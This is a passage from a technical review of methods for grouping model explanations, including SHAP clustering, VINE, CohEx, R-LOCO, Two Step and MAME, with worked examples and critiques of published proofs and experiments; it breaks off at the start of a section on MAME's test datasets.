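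The clusters depend on the model as well as the data. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a decision tree, a boosted tree model (XGBoost) and a neural network on each of three datasets. All three models recovered the four main clusters in the artificial data, although the decision tree also produced many tiny ones because its SHAP values bunch together by leaf. On images of handwritten digits, the neural network was the most accurate model, at 98%, but its SHAP values separated only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 and left the other six in one mass. Lin and Fukuyama's explanation is that the network recognises strokes wherever they occur, while SHAP assigns credit to fixed pixels, so the same stroke at different positions in two images produces different explanations.

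Their third dataset came from an Alzheimer's study of 2,422 patients. The XGBoost model's SHAP values fell into eight clusters, two of which contained patients with Alzheimer's disease. The model relied more on a short cognitive test for one of these clusters, and more on a rating from interviews with the patient and a carer for the other. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups might benefit from different treatments. That is a large step, because both features measure symptoms, and the clusters describe how the model reaches its prediction, not what causes the disease. The neural network's SHAP values showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, but it was also trained on a smaller sample, because only 737 patients had complete records. Lin and Fukuyama also warn that the plotting method can show clusters that do not exist.

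A SHAP value depends on the applicant's own feature value as well as on the model's rule. In the loan model, employees with incomes of 20 and 80 get SHAP values of −10 and +20 for income, although the model applies the same formula to both. Clustering SHAP values therefore groups people who get similar scores for similar reasons, and it may split people to whom a single rule applies.

The second limit is that effects can cancel when averaged within a correctly chosen group, just as they did in the global average. Suppose the clustering did return exactly the employees. Debt contributes −5 for an employee who owes 20 and +5 for one who owes nothing, and these values average zero over all employees. The cluster's waterfall plot would show a drop of ten points for status and none for debt. Plotting the SHAP values against debt within the group would show the slope.

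### Clustering ICE curves

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters the ICE curves of one feature at a time, comparing their slopes instead of their heights. For each cluster, it then fits a decision tree with the single split that best separates the cluster's members from the rest, and uses that split as the cluster's label, such as "not a working day". If two labels use the same feature and direction, and their thresholds differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range, VINE merges the clusters.

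On the bicycle-rental data, the average curve for hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a cluster, labelled as weekends and holidays, in which rentals rise more steadily and the peaks are much weaker. The analyst did not have to suspect beforehand that working days mattered in order to find this cluster.

Britton measured fidelity by predicting each case's output, reading its value off the relevant curve for every feature and adding the results. VINE's curves matched the model better than partial dependence plots did on all three datasets. They also did better than the cases' own ICE curves on two, perhaps because averaging similar curves removes some noise. The labels seem to reflect real interactions. Between 60% and 66% of them used one of the three features that, by a standard measure, interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, compared with 23%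 to 30% for features chosen at random.

*REPID* (2022) criticises VINE for looking for the interacting feature only after it has fixed the clusters. In one example, two clusters divided the curves sensibly, but five did not. VINE also does not measure or rank the interactions. Its clusters can describe impossible cases. An early version reported unusually low rentals when the season was spring and the month was between July and December, because an ICE curve changes the month but keeps the season fixed. Britton counts this finding as a success because it reveals that one of the two features is redundant, but it is meaningless as an explanation of rentals.

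### Recalculating explanations inside each group

Clustering finished explanations has another weakness, which Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CohEx*, call leakage. The model's behaviour elsewhere affects local explanations, as it did for the refused applicant's debt, and averaging over a group does not remove this effect. Two models that agree on every employee but differ on other inputs could therefore produce different explanations for the same employees.

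CohEx responds by calculating the explanations again inside each group:

1. Pick some cases at random as centres, and assign every other case to the nearest centre.
2. Explain each case again, using only the members of its own group as comparison data.
3. Average the explanations in each group.
4. Move, add or remove centres to make the explanations within groups more alike.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the groups stop improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

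The loop is necessary because the explanations and the groups depend on each other. If it puts all the employees in one group, the refused applicant's values become −10 for debt and zero for status. Even then, the new signed values for debt average zero over all employees, so a useful summary of the group would have to average their absolute values or use slopes.

Every CohEx group consists of the cases nearest to one centre in the feature space. Groups therefore never overlap, and a new case joins the group with the nearest centre, but the borders may depend on combinations of many features and be hard to describe briefly. Meng and colleagues also propose a test for leakage, in which they replace some of the model's outputs outside a group with random ones and measure how much the group's explanation changes. LIME explanations can still leak to some extent, because LIME's altered copies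 of a case may fall outside the group. Meng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, but on measures that they designed themselves. The loop also takes a lot of computation, since it explains every case again in each round.

Cohort Shapley has a similar name but uses groups to explain a single case. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) object to methods that mix the features of different people, which can create a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, so they use only real cases. For the refused applicant, revealing "employee" narrows the comparison to employees on file, and revealing the debt narrows it to employees with a similar debt. The average score of the remaining people changes at each step, and the Shapley formula divides the changes among the features. With four features there are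 16 such groups, all built around this one applicant, and the result is an ordinary local explanation.

This approach can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use. If a lender's model excludes race but uses postcodes that correlate with it, Cohort Shapley can give race a non-zero value. That helps an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

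### R-LOCO: clustering by loss of accuracy

R-LOCO, the method that *Regional Explanations* proposes, uses a different kind of number. LOCO stands for "leave out covariates", where covariates are features, and the R stands for "regional". The method has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features and, for each feature, another model without it.
2. For each case, score each feature by how much worse the prediction becomes when the feature is missing.
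3. Cluster the cases on these scores.
4. Give every case the average scores of its cluster.

For numerical outcomes, the score of feature *j* for a case with features *x* and outcome *y* is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\bigl(y - f_{-j}(x)\bigr)^2 - \bigl(y - f_0(x)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where *f*₀ is the model with all features, *f*₋ⱼ is the model without feature *j*, and σ² is the variance of the outcomes. To explain a black box, *y* is the black box's output. R-LOCO needs only a fixed list of inputs and outputs, so it works even if the owner allows no new queries. In return, its scores depend on how well the newly trained models imitate the black box.

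For example, the two-formula model from the previous section uses *X*₁ + *X*₂ when *X*₆ is at or below 0 and *X*₃ + *X*₄ otherwise. In a case with *x*₁ = 0.2, *x*₃ = 0.8 and *X*₆ below 0, the best guess without *X*₁ is off by 0.2, so *X*₁ scores 0.2² = 0.04 before the division by σ². Removing *X*₃ doesn't change the prediction, so *X*₃ scores zero. Over all cases with *X*₆ at or below 0, the average scores are 1/3 for *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₆ and zero for the rest.

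Every case in the group receives those averages. They show which features matter in that part of the data, but not how much each one contributed to a particular prediction or in which direction. Amoukou and Brunel prove that the scores of features such as *X*₁ to *X*₄ depend only on the active formula if the cluster lies entirely on one side of the border. Clustering errors change the scores proportionately. If a tenth of the cluster came from the other side, *X*₃ would score about 0.03 instead of zero.

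The comparison of methods used three artificial models with known active features, and each test was run 50 times. For a case with *k* active features, the measure was how many of them appeared among the method's top *k*. Features that switch between formulas, such as *X*₆, were not counted.

| Active features found | Linear formulas | Non-linear formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
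| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO clustering on raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO without groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

In the linear column, which is the two-formula model, the measured figure for Shapley values is only 41%. Ranking features by the size of their exact Shapley values from the previous section should find 43/54 of the active features, or about 80%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so R-LOCO's real lead over Shapley values on this model is probably much smaller than it appears in the table.

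Most of the improvement in the table comes from averaging leave-out scores over groups, even rough ones, since clustering on raw inputs still finds 89% of the active features in the linear test. Clustering on importance adds eight percentage points in that test, twelve in the non-linear test and only two in the test with interactions.

The number of clusters had little effect on the results of the linear test. With *k*-means, which assigns each case to the nearest of *k* centres, R-LOCO found 96% to 98% of the active features with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. Extra clusters do little harm as long as each one stays within a single formula and has enough members to average, but using too few can mix formulas. For the model with interactions, which has four true groups, the result was lowest with two clusters (57%) and highest with twenty (64%).

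### Is importance a better basis than the inputs?

Amoukou and Brunel argue theoretically for clustering on importance, again using the two-formula model and *k*-means with two clusters. They take the averages of the two true groups as the centres. In the input space, these centres differ only in *X*₆ (−0.5 in one and 0.5 in the other), so assigning each case to the nearer centre splits the data on the sign of *X*₆. They consider this a weakness because clustering "merely rediscovers" the switching feature, but the split puts every case in the right group. In the importance space, assigning cases to the nearer centre means comparing the scores of *X*₁ and *X*₂ with those of *X*₃ and *X*₄, which also puts every case in the right group.

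Clustering works in either space when the correct centres are given, so the argument is no reason to prefer one. The spaces differ in whether an algorithm would find those centres by itself. The inputs are spread evenly, so splitting on any of the six features gives equally compact clusters, and nothing singles out *X*₆. The importance scores contain a signal that does, because each case scores zero on one pair of features. In an example in the paper that is consistent with this, Amoukou and Brunel trained small decision trees to predict which cluster a case belonged to. The first split was on *X*₆ at 0 for clusters based on importance, and on *X*₅, which the model never uses, for clusters based on inputs.

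### Real data and new cases

Two further tests used XGBoost models trained on real datasets, Diabetes and California. Amoukou and Brunel set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked features, which should raise the error only slightly if the ranking is good. On Diabetes, R-LOCO beat every other method. On California, it was best at identifying the top three features, while FDT, an earlier method that looks for regions where explanation methods agree, was slightly better on the rest of the top ranking. R-LOCO was better at identifying unimportant features. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them did no better on Diabetes than using each case's own SHAP values.

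These results deserve some caution because zero is not a neutral value for many features. An income of zero, for example, means that an applicant is very poor, not that their income is unknown. The test also measures loss of accuracy, which is the basis of R-LOCO's scores, whereas SHAP values explain the prediction whether or not it is accurate. On California, R-LOCO took 33.6 seconds in total, compared with 34.7 for LIME and 20.7 for SHAP. Almost all of R-LOCO's time went into training, and explaining the cases afterwards took 0.03 seconds.

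R-LOCO explains a new case by assigning it to an existing cluster. The published rule sums the distances from the new case to all members of each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest total. As written, this favours small clusters. A cluster of 100 cases, each at a distance of 1, has a total of 100, while a cluster of five cases, each at a distance of 10, has a total of 50, so the rule picks the second cluster even though its members are farther away. Dividing each total by the number of members would remove this bias.

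### Effects with opposite signs

*Regional Explanations* includes an example where R-LOCO's clustering fails:

$$f = X_2 \cdot \operatorname{sign}(X_1)$$

The prediction is *x*₂ when *X*₁ is positive and −*x*₂ when it is negative. If *X*₂ averages zero, the best guess when either feature is left out is zero, so both features score *x*₂² in both groups. The loan model has the same structure. Debt scores (debt − 10)² and status scores debt² for both employees and the self-employed, so R-LOCO could not separate the two groups.

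Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed differences *f* − *f*₋ⱼ to the squared ones. This works for the loan model, where the signed difference for status is minus the debt for employees and plus the debt for the self-employed. It does not work for their own example, although they write that the two groups become easy to distinguish. There, both signed differences equal *f*, so the full description of a case is (*f*², *f*², *f*, *f*). The signs separate high predictions from low ones but do not separate the two groups. For example, a case with *X*₁ negative and *x*₂ = −0.5 and a case with *X*₁ positive and *x*₂ = 0.5 both have a prediction of 0.5, so their descriptions are identical.

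The slope of *X*₂ would separate the groups, since it is −1 on one side and +1 on the other. LIME estimates slopes, so its explanations are a natural input for clustering when effects have opposite signs.

### Two Step: convex clustering of LIME explanations

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues describe a method that clusters LIME explanations into a full tree, from single cases to the whole dataset. They call it Two Step, because it first makes all the explanations and then merges them, and they use it as a comparison for MAME. The merging uses convex clustering, which gives every case an adjustable copy of its explanation and solves

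$$\min_{\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_n}\ \sum_{i}\lVert \omega_i-\tilde\theta_i\rVert_2^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde\theta_i-\tilde\theta_j\rVert_2$$

Here ω*ᵢ* is the finished LIME explanation of case *i* and θ̃*ᵢ* is the adjusted copy. The first sum keeps each copy close to the original. The second is the fusion penalty, which penalizes differences between copies. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly the copies for cases *i* and *j* are pulled together, and a weight of zero means no link between them. Raising the penalty strength β from zero pulls the copies together until they merge.

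Take three cases whose explanations are the single numbers 1, 2 and 6. Link the first to the second and the second to the third, each with a weight of 1. The problem is then to minimise

$$(\tilde\theta_1-1)^2+(\tilde\theta_2-2)^2+(\tilde\theta_3-6)^2+\beta\bigl(|\tilde\theta_1-\tilde\theta_2|+|\tilde\theta_2-\tilde\theta_3|\bigr)$$

While all three copies are apart, the first rises to 1 + β/2 and the third falls to 6 − β/2. The second stays at 2 because the pulls from its two neighbours cancel. The first two meet at β = 2, where 1 + β/2 = 2. From then on they move together, at 1.5 + β/4, and they meet the third at β = 6, where 1.5 + β/4 = 6 − β/2.

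| β | First copy | Second copy | Third copy | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The copies become exactly equal because the penalty uses unsquared distances. With squared distances, the pull between two copies would weaken as they got closer, and they would never become equal. Recording each merger as β rises gives the tree.

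The result depends on the links as well as the numbers. If the first and second cases are each linked to the third but not to each other, 2 and 6 merge first, at β = 8/3, and 1 joins them at β = 4, even though 1 and 2 are the closest pair. Units matter too, unless the user first puts the features on a common scale. If debt were measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its slopes of −1 and +1 would become −0.001 and +0.001, and the difference between employees and the self-employed would add very little to the penalty.

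Each group's fitted value is also biased toward those of other groups. When the first two cases merge, their shared value is 2, although their explanations average 1.5. Two Step therefore reports the median of the explanations in each group. For the original numbers, the median is 1.5 for the first pair and 2 for all three cases.

A median can still describe a mixed group badly. If 51% of applicants were employees, the median debt slope for the whole dataset would be −1, which has the wrong sign for the other 49%. Two Step would not detect this error, because its objective compares explanations only with one another, not with the model's predictions.

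## Fitting all the explanations together: the MAME tree

MAME fits all the explanations in one calculation while merging them. It keeps the altered copies that LIME creates of each case and fits the explanations to the black box's outputs for these copies. As in Two Step, a growing fusion penalty merges linked explanations into larger groups.

### The objective

For *n* cases, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues minimise

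$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{z\in\mathcal N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z)^{\top}\theta_i\bigr)^2+\alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr]+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2$$

Here θ*ᵢ* is the explanation of case *i*, a list of *p* coefficients. *N*ᵢ is the set of altered copies of case *i*, and ψ is the weight of each copy, as in LIME. The function *g*, which the user chooses beforehand, turns a case into the numbers that the coefficients multiply. In the published experiments, *g* leaves numerical features unchanged and gives each category its own yes-or-no column, but it could also add squares or other transformations.

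The first term is local fit, the same weighted squared error that LIME minimises for a single case.

The term with α*ᵢ* is the Lasso's penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which keeps explanations short. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tune α*ᵢ* separately for each case until its explanation has five non-zero coefficients. The paper's meta-reviewer asked them to discuss how this tuning limits the size of dataset that MAME can handle. In the published version, they answer that the tuning happens only once, before any merging, and that a fast method exists for it.

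The last term is the fusion penalty. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ come from the prior graph, the user's list of pairs of cases whose explanations should be similar.

When β is zero, nothing connects the cases, and the problem splits into *n* separate LIME fits, which are the leaves of the tree. When β is very large, linked cases must have equal explanations, so each connected part of the graph ends up with a single explanation. Chi and Lange (2013), in *Splitting Methods for Convex Clustering*, proved the corresponding result for convex clustering, where a connected graph collapses to one point at some finite penalty.

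If the bank linked employees only to employees and the self-employed only to the self-employed, the graph would have two disconnected parts. No penalty would then merge the debt coefficients of −1 and +1, so there would be no global explanation. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore assume that the graph is connected.

### Why some cases count more than others

The local-fit term is the real difference between MAME and Two Step. Suppose that an explanation has only one coefficient, for debt, and ignore the sparsity penalty. The squared error is then a quadratic function of that coefficient, and we can rewrite the fit term for case *i* as

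$$a_i(\theta_i-\omega_i)^2+\text{constant},\qquad a_i=\sum_{z\in\mathcal N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\,z^2$$

where ω*ᵢ* is the coefficient that LIME would give and *z* is the debt of an altered copy. The fit weight *a*ᵢ is the price of a wrong coefficient. If the debt coefficient is off by 0.1, the predicted score is off by 2 points for an applicant who owes 20, but only by 0.5 points for one who owes 5. Because the errors are squared, the first applicant's fit weight is about 16 times as large. (If the explanation also has an intercept, the fit weight depends on how much debt varies among the copies, not on how large it is.)

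In the earlier chain example, three cases had the explanations 1, 2 and 6 and counted equally. Now give them fit weights of 3, 1 and 1 and keep the same two links. The problem becomes

$$3(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-2)^2+(\theta_3-6)^2+\beta\bigl(|\theta_1-\theta_2|+|\theta_2-\theta_3|\bigr)$$

The first coefficient now rises only to 1 + β/6, because the same pull moves it a third as far as before. The second stays at 2 and the third falls to 6 − β/2, as they did in Two Step. The first two meet at β = 6, when 1 + β/6 = 2. They then move together as 1.25 + β/8 and meet the third at β = 7.6.

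| β | First case | Second case | Third case | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

As in Two Step, the third case has pulled the pair's value upwards, so MAME fits each group again without the fusion penalty. In this example the new values are averages weighted by the fit weights:

$$\frac{3\times1+2}{4}=1.25,\qquad\frac{3\times1+2+6}{5}=2.2$$

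For the pair, a value of 1.25 adds 0.75 to the squared error, while Two Step's median of 1.5 adds 1.0. The group explanation is closer to the coefficient of the first case, where an error reduces fidelity the most. Two Step cannot make this adjustment because it uses only the finished explanations, 1, 2 and 6, which don't show how much an error in each would matter.

With several features, the fit weight becomes a table of *p* by *p* numbers,

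$$A_i=\sum_{z\in\mathcal N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\,g(z)g(z)^{\top}$$

and the cost of using θ*ᵢ* instead of ω*ᵢ* is (θ*ᵢ* − ω*ᵢ*)ᵀ*A*ᵢ(θ*ᵢ* − ω*ᵢ*). Two Step amounts to replacing every *A*ᵢ with the identity matrix, so an error of 0.1 costs the same in any coefficient of any case. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Supplement for Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, call Two Step a special case of MAME and ran both methods on the same code.

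*A*ᵢ depends on the altered copies and their weights, but not on the black box. So if we set aside the sparsity penalty, a program that saved *A*ᵢ with each LIME explanation could build the MAME tree later without querying the black box again.

The fit weights affect which cases merge as well as the groups' values, and they can lead to a worse merger. In the chain example, if the first case's fit weight is raised from 3 to 5, its coefficient reaches only 1.8 by β = 8. The third case's coefficient reaches 2 at that point, so the second case merges with the third instead of the first. This merger adds 8 to the squared error, whereas merging the first two cases would have added less than 1. MAME takes fidelity into account, but it doesn't always make the merger that adds the least error.

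Pooling the altered copies also makes a group's explanation much less sensitive than a leaf's to which copies LIME happened to draw. Most of the published experiments used only ten copies per case, so each leaf fits five non-zero coefficients to ten points. A group of 50 cases has 500 copies, although its explanation has to cover more varied cases.

### Splitting the calculation into easy steps

The objective is hard to minimise in one piece because the fusion penalty, unlike the smooth fit term, is not differentiable where two linked explanations are equal, which is where they merge into a group. MAME therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which Chi and Lange had applied to convex clustering. ADMM gives each difficult term its own copy of the unknowns, solves for each copy separately, and pushes the copies towards agreement.

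MAME keeps a second copy of the explanations for the sparsity term and a list of differences, one per link, for the fusion penalty. One pass has four steps:

1. Update the explanations so that they fit the black box while staying near the second copy and the listed differences. This is a least-squares problem, and MAME solves it approximately with ten steps of a standard method called conjugate gradients.
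2. Update the second copy by moving every coefficient a fixed distance towards zero. Any coefficient that would cross zero stops there.
3. Update the differences by shortening each one by β*w*ᵢⱼ/ρ, where ρ is a constant that MAME sets to 2. With β = 1 and a link weight of 1, a difference of length 3 shrinks to 2.5, and one of length 0.4 becomes exactly zero.
4. Record how far the explanations still disagree with the second copy and the differences, and add this to a running total that corrects the next pass.

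An exact solver would repeat these steps at each value of β until the solution stopped changing. MAME makes one pass at each value, then multiplies β by 1.01 and continues from the result. Weylandt, Nagorski and Allen (2019) developed this shortcut for convex clustering in *Dynamic Visualization and Fast Computation for Convex Clustering via Algorithmic Regularization*. It works because a 1% change in β hardly changes the exact solution, so each pass starts close to it. MAME starts from β = 10⁻¹⁰ and needs about 2,300 passes to reach β = 1.

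After each pass, the algorithm checks every link. If the difference on a link is smaller than one millionth, the algorithm joins the two cases and any groups they already belong to. Each of these unions adds a parent node to the tree. The passes stop when all the differences are almost zero. MAME then runs one Lasso regression for each node, on the altered copies of all its members, to get the explanation that the user sees. The tree for the pump data had 426 levels, so a user has to pick a few to read.

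In an appendix, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues estimate the cost of one pass as

$$O\bigl(pn(p+n)\bigr)$$

assuming that the number of links grows in proportion to the number of cases. Almost all of this comes from the first step, since the others take time proportional to *pn*. With 5,000 cases and 21 features, *pn*(*p* + *n*) is about 527 million, and every pass costs that much again. When there are many more cases than features, doubling the number of cases makes a pass roughly four times as slow.

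A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues saw the method's running time as an obstacle to practical use, but the estimate may be too high. The *n*² term seems to come from multiplying the explanations by a table with one row per case and one column per link. Each link joins two cases, so each column has only two non-zero entries. If the program skipped the zeros, this multiplication would take time proportional to the number of links.

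### How accurate the shortcut is

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the single-pass method's solutions and the exact ones converge as the multiplier approaches 1 and the starting value of β approaches zero. Every exact solution then has an approximate solution close to it, and every approximate solution is close to an exact one. The theorem averages both distances over the path. Weylandt and colleagues had proved a stronger version for convex clustering, which limits the largest distance instead.

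The proof for MAME follows the one by Weylandt and colleagues for convex clustering, which relies on each case's fit term having a single best point and rising steeply in every direction away from it. MAME's fit term lacks this property whenever there are more features than altered copies, because many different sets of coefficients then fit the copies equally well. This happens with one of the test datasets, which has 128 features and ten copies of each case.

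Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues cite a result showing that ADMM can converge quickly without the property. But when they prove that the solution changes gradually with β, they write the fit term as a plain squared distance, as in convex clustering. The theorem is therefore better supported for datasets with few features.

The paper also compares the two methods on a small dataset of 392 cars, using seven multipliers between 1.01 and 1.5. The single-pass method was about ten times as fast as exact solving at every multiplier, and its solutions got closer to the exact ones as the multiplier approached 1. This dataset has seven features, fewer than the number of copies, so it doesn't test the doubtful case.

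Even accurate coefficients can give an incomplete tree. If several mergers happen between one β and the next, the algorithm detects them together and cannot determine their order. Weylandt and colleagues measured how much of the full tree their method recovered in convex clustering. With a multiplier of 1.01, it found 42% of the distinct groupings for 438 breast-cancer patients and 23% for 841 literary texts. Solving the problem exactly at 1,000 evenly spaced penalties took far longer on the patient data and found 37%.

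Weylandt and colleagues recovered every grouping by stepping back whenever several mergers coincided. The published MAME algorithm does not do this, so it can miss some groupings. This matters little to someone who wants four groups, as long as the missing groupings are near the leaves.

### Linked explanations can move apart

According to a lemma in the MAME paper, the distance between two linked explanations never grows as β increases. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues use this lemma to show that the method forms a tree, since it implies that merged explanations never separate.

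The lemma is false. Take five cases with one coefficient each, whose separate explanations are 0, 1, 10, 10 and 10. All have a fit weight of 1 and no sparsity penalty, and the second case is linked to each of the others with a weight of 1. MAME minimises

$$\theta_1^2+(\theta_2-1)^2+\sum_{j=3}^{5}(\theta_j-10)^2+\beta\Bigl(|\theta_1-\theta_2|+\sum_{j=3}^{5}|\theta_2-\theta_j|\Bigr)$$

While the values are still apart and in this order, setting the derivatives to zero gives

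$$2\theta_1-\beta=0,\qquad 2(\theta_2-1)+\beta-3\beta=0,\qquad 2(\theta_j-10)+\beta=0$$

The solutions are θ₁ = β/2, θ₂ = 1 + β and θⱼ = 10 − β/2. One link pulls θ₂ down and three pull it up, so it rises twice as fast as θ₁.

| β | First case | Second case | Other three | Gap between the first two | Sum of the four linked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 24 |
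| 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 12.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two cases grows from 1 to 1.5 at β = 1 and to 4 at β = 6. Although these two cases started much closer to each other than to the rest, the second joins the three tens before the first does.

The proof sketch in the supplement is by contradiction. If a pair moved apart from one level to the next, the reasoning goes, the other terms of the objective must have fallen enough to offset the larger penalty, so the solution at the previous level could not have been the best one. But a wider gap does not necessarily mean a larger penalty, because other gaps can shrink by more. The argument does show that the sum of all the weighted gaps never grows. In the table, this sum falls from 28 to 24 while the first gap widens.

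The failure is even clearer when the first explanation changes from 0 to 1, making the separate explanations 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10. If the first two stayed equal, their shared value would be 1 + 0.75β. Reaching that value would take an upward pull of 1.5β on the first case, but its only link can exert at most β. The two therefore separate as soon as β is above 0, moving to 1 + β/2 and 1 + β. At β = 1, the five values are 1.5, 2, 9.5, 9.5 and 9.5.

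Researchers on convex clustering already knew that merged cases can split. *Clusterpath* (Hocking, Joulin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with four cases, two features and link weights of 1, 9 and 20. It also proves that splits cannot occur if every pair of cases has a link of equal weight and the penalty adds up the absolute differences feature by feature. MAME uses straight-line distance instead. *Fast tree inference with weighted fusion penalties* (2014) notes that whether splits can occur depends on both the weights and the measure of distance.

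Some choices of weights do guarantee a tree for straight-line distance. *Recovering Trees with Convex Clustering* (2018) proves this for weights that follow a given tree and shrink by a large enough factor at each level up. The required factor depends on the data. Chi and Lange also write that splits do not occur very often in practice, and Weylandt and colleagues have seen them only in "pathological situations".

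MAME's default prior graph is a chain, in which a case has at most two links. With a single coefficient, no case in a chain moves away from a neighbour, because the pull from one neighbour can cancel the pull from the other but never outweigh it. With several features, a gap between neighbours can widen even in a chain. If two features are correlated among a case's altered copies, a pull on one coefficient also shifts the other, and that shift can widen the gap.

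The MAME algorithm still always produces a tree because it never undoes a union, which is a simpler reason than the lemma. With the explanations 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10, it joins the first two cases in its first pass, and they stay in one group however far their coefficients later drift apart. When the second case's coefficient matches that of the three tens at β = 6, the first case joins them as well, although its coefficient is only 4. The exact solution would group only the second case with the tens and leave the first alone, even though the two have identical explanations, so the algorithm's tree is arguably more sensible here.

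Permanent unions can cause problems in other situations. The algorithm makes only one pass for each β, so a difference can drop below the threshold before the calculation has settled, and no later pass can undo a mistaken union. The coefficients behind the tree may also no longer match its groups, although the final refit still gives every group one explanation.

Two later papers on convex clustering deal with splits more thoroughly. Zhang and Terada's *Tree-Guided $L_1$-Convex Clustering* (2025) prevents them by requiring merged cases to share one value in all later calculations, and *Convex Clustering through MM* (2022) also keeps merged clusters from splitting. Chi and Lange instead allow splits so that their result is the true minimum at every penalty, which means their output may not be a tree.

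### Where the prior graph comes from

Two cases can merge only if links in the prior graph connect them, so the graph determines which groups are possible. An expert can supply the graph, which in one of the pump studies contained 2,155 links between pumps from the same group of manufacturers. Most users lack the knowledge to do this. One NeurIPS reviewer called the need for a prior graph the method's biggest "Achilles heel", because real datasets rarely come with one. The reviewer also worried that a wrong graph might produce neat, uniform groups that users would trust too much.

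The default graph can be built without an expert, by sorting the cases by the black box's output and linking each one to the next with a weight of 1. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that similar predictions must have similar explanations. Another reviewer objected that a classifier can produce the same output for very different reasons, and suggested linking cases with similar inputs instead.

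The loan model shows that the objection is right. Consider four applicants, sorted by score:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, employee | 40 | 6 | 20 | 42 | −1 |
| B, self-employed | 20 | 1 | 4 | 46 | +1 |
| C, employee | 40 | 5 | 10 | 50 | −1 |
| D, self-employed | 30 | 2 | 5 | 54 | +1 |

Their other coefficients are the same, so only debt affects the merging. Suppose all four have equal fit weights. The default chain links A to B, B to C and C to D. Both of B's neighbours pull its debt coefficient down and both of C's pull C's up, so B and C merge at β = 1 with a coefficient of zero, which is wrong for both. A and D join them at β = 2. No level of the tree separates employees from the self-employed.

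Suppose the graph instead links A to C and B to D, with one link between B and C to connect it. The two employees merge straight away with a coefficient of −1, and so do the two self-employed applicants with +1. The two groups stay separate until β = 4. This is the ideal tree, but the user had to know already that status was the feature that mattered in order to draw the graph.

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues concede part of the objection in the published paper. They write that the graph biases the tree, "particularly in the lower levels", and that users must create the graph carefully from domain knowledge or by experiment. They also report that the default gave good results in their tests.

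With the default chain, though, the effect extends to every level below the root. Each group consists of neighbours in the sorted list, so it is a band of predictions, such as scores from 42 to 50. The two groups in the pump illustration also came from the default chain, so they were bands of predicted failure probability, even though an expert recognised different manufacturers in them. Such bands can be useful when the model arrives at high and low scores in different ways, but they cannot show that it arrives at the same score in two different ways.

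A graph based on inputs avoids this restriction. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. They say it will work well if cases that are similar by the chosen measure have similar explanations. That condition is not easy to meet. In the loan data, most measures would treat an employee and a self-employed applicant who are otherwise alike as close neighbours, even though debt has opposite effects on their scores.

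Convex clustering suggests a third graph. According to Zhang and Terada, its users commonly link each item to its nearest neighbours among the items they are clustering, and give closer pairs larger weights. For MAME, the items would be the LIME explanations at the leaves. Employees would then be linked to employees without anyone specifying status as the reason. However, any errors in the leaf explanations would affect the graph, and it might need a few extra links to connect its separate parts.

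The size of the weights matters too. *The Why and How of Convex Clustering* (Chi, Molstad and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 25 points in five clear clusters, with every pair of points linked. When all the weights are equal, the points merge all at once, with no intermediate groups. When links within clusters have ten times the weight of the others, the five clusters form first.

Users can compare graphs without knowing the right groups in advance, because they can measure how well each tree's explanations match the black box. For the four applicants, the default chain produces a tree with three groups and then one. The three groups already have an error because B and C share a coefficient of zero. The graph based on status has no error with only two groups. A fair comparison would use new cases and the same number of groups for each graph. Each additional graph requires building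 another tree.

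## How MAME was tested and what the results show

The evidence on MAME dates from 2020 and comes from its designers, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues. They measured how closely its explanations matched black-box models on unseen cases, asked data scientists to use the explanations to predict a model's outputs, and showed groups of oil pumps to an industry expert. They compared MAME mainly with Two Step, which clusters finished LIME explanations, and SP-LIME, which selects a few of them. No later paper appears to have repeated these experiments.

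### Five datasets and two types of model

| Dataset | Cases | Features | What the black box predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
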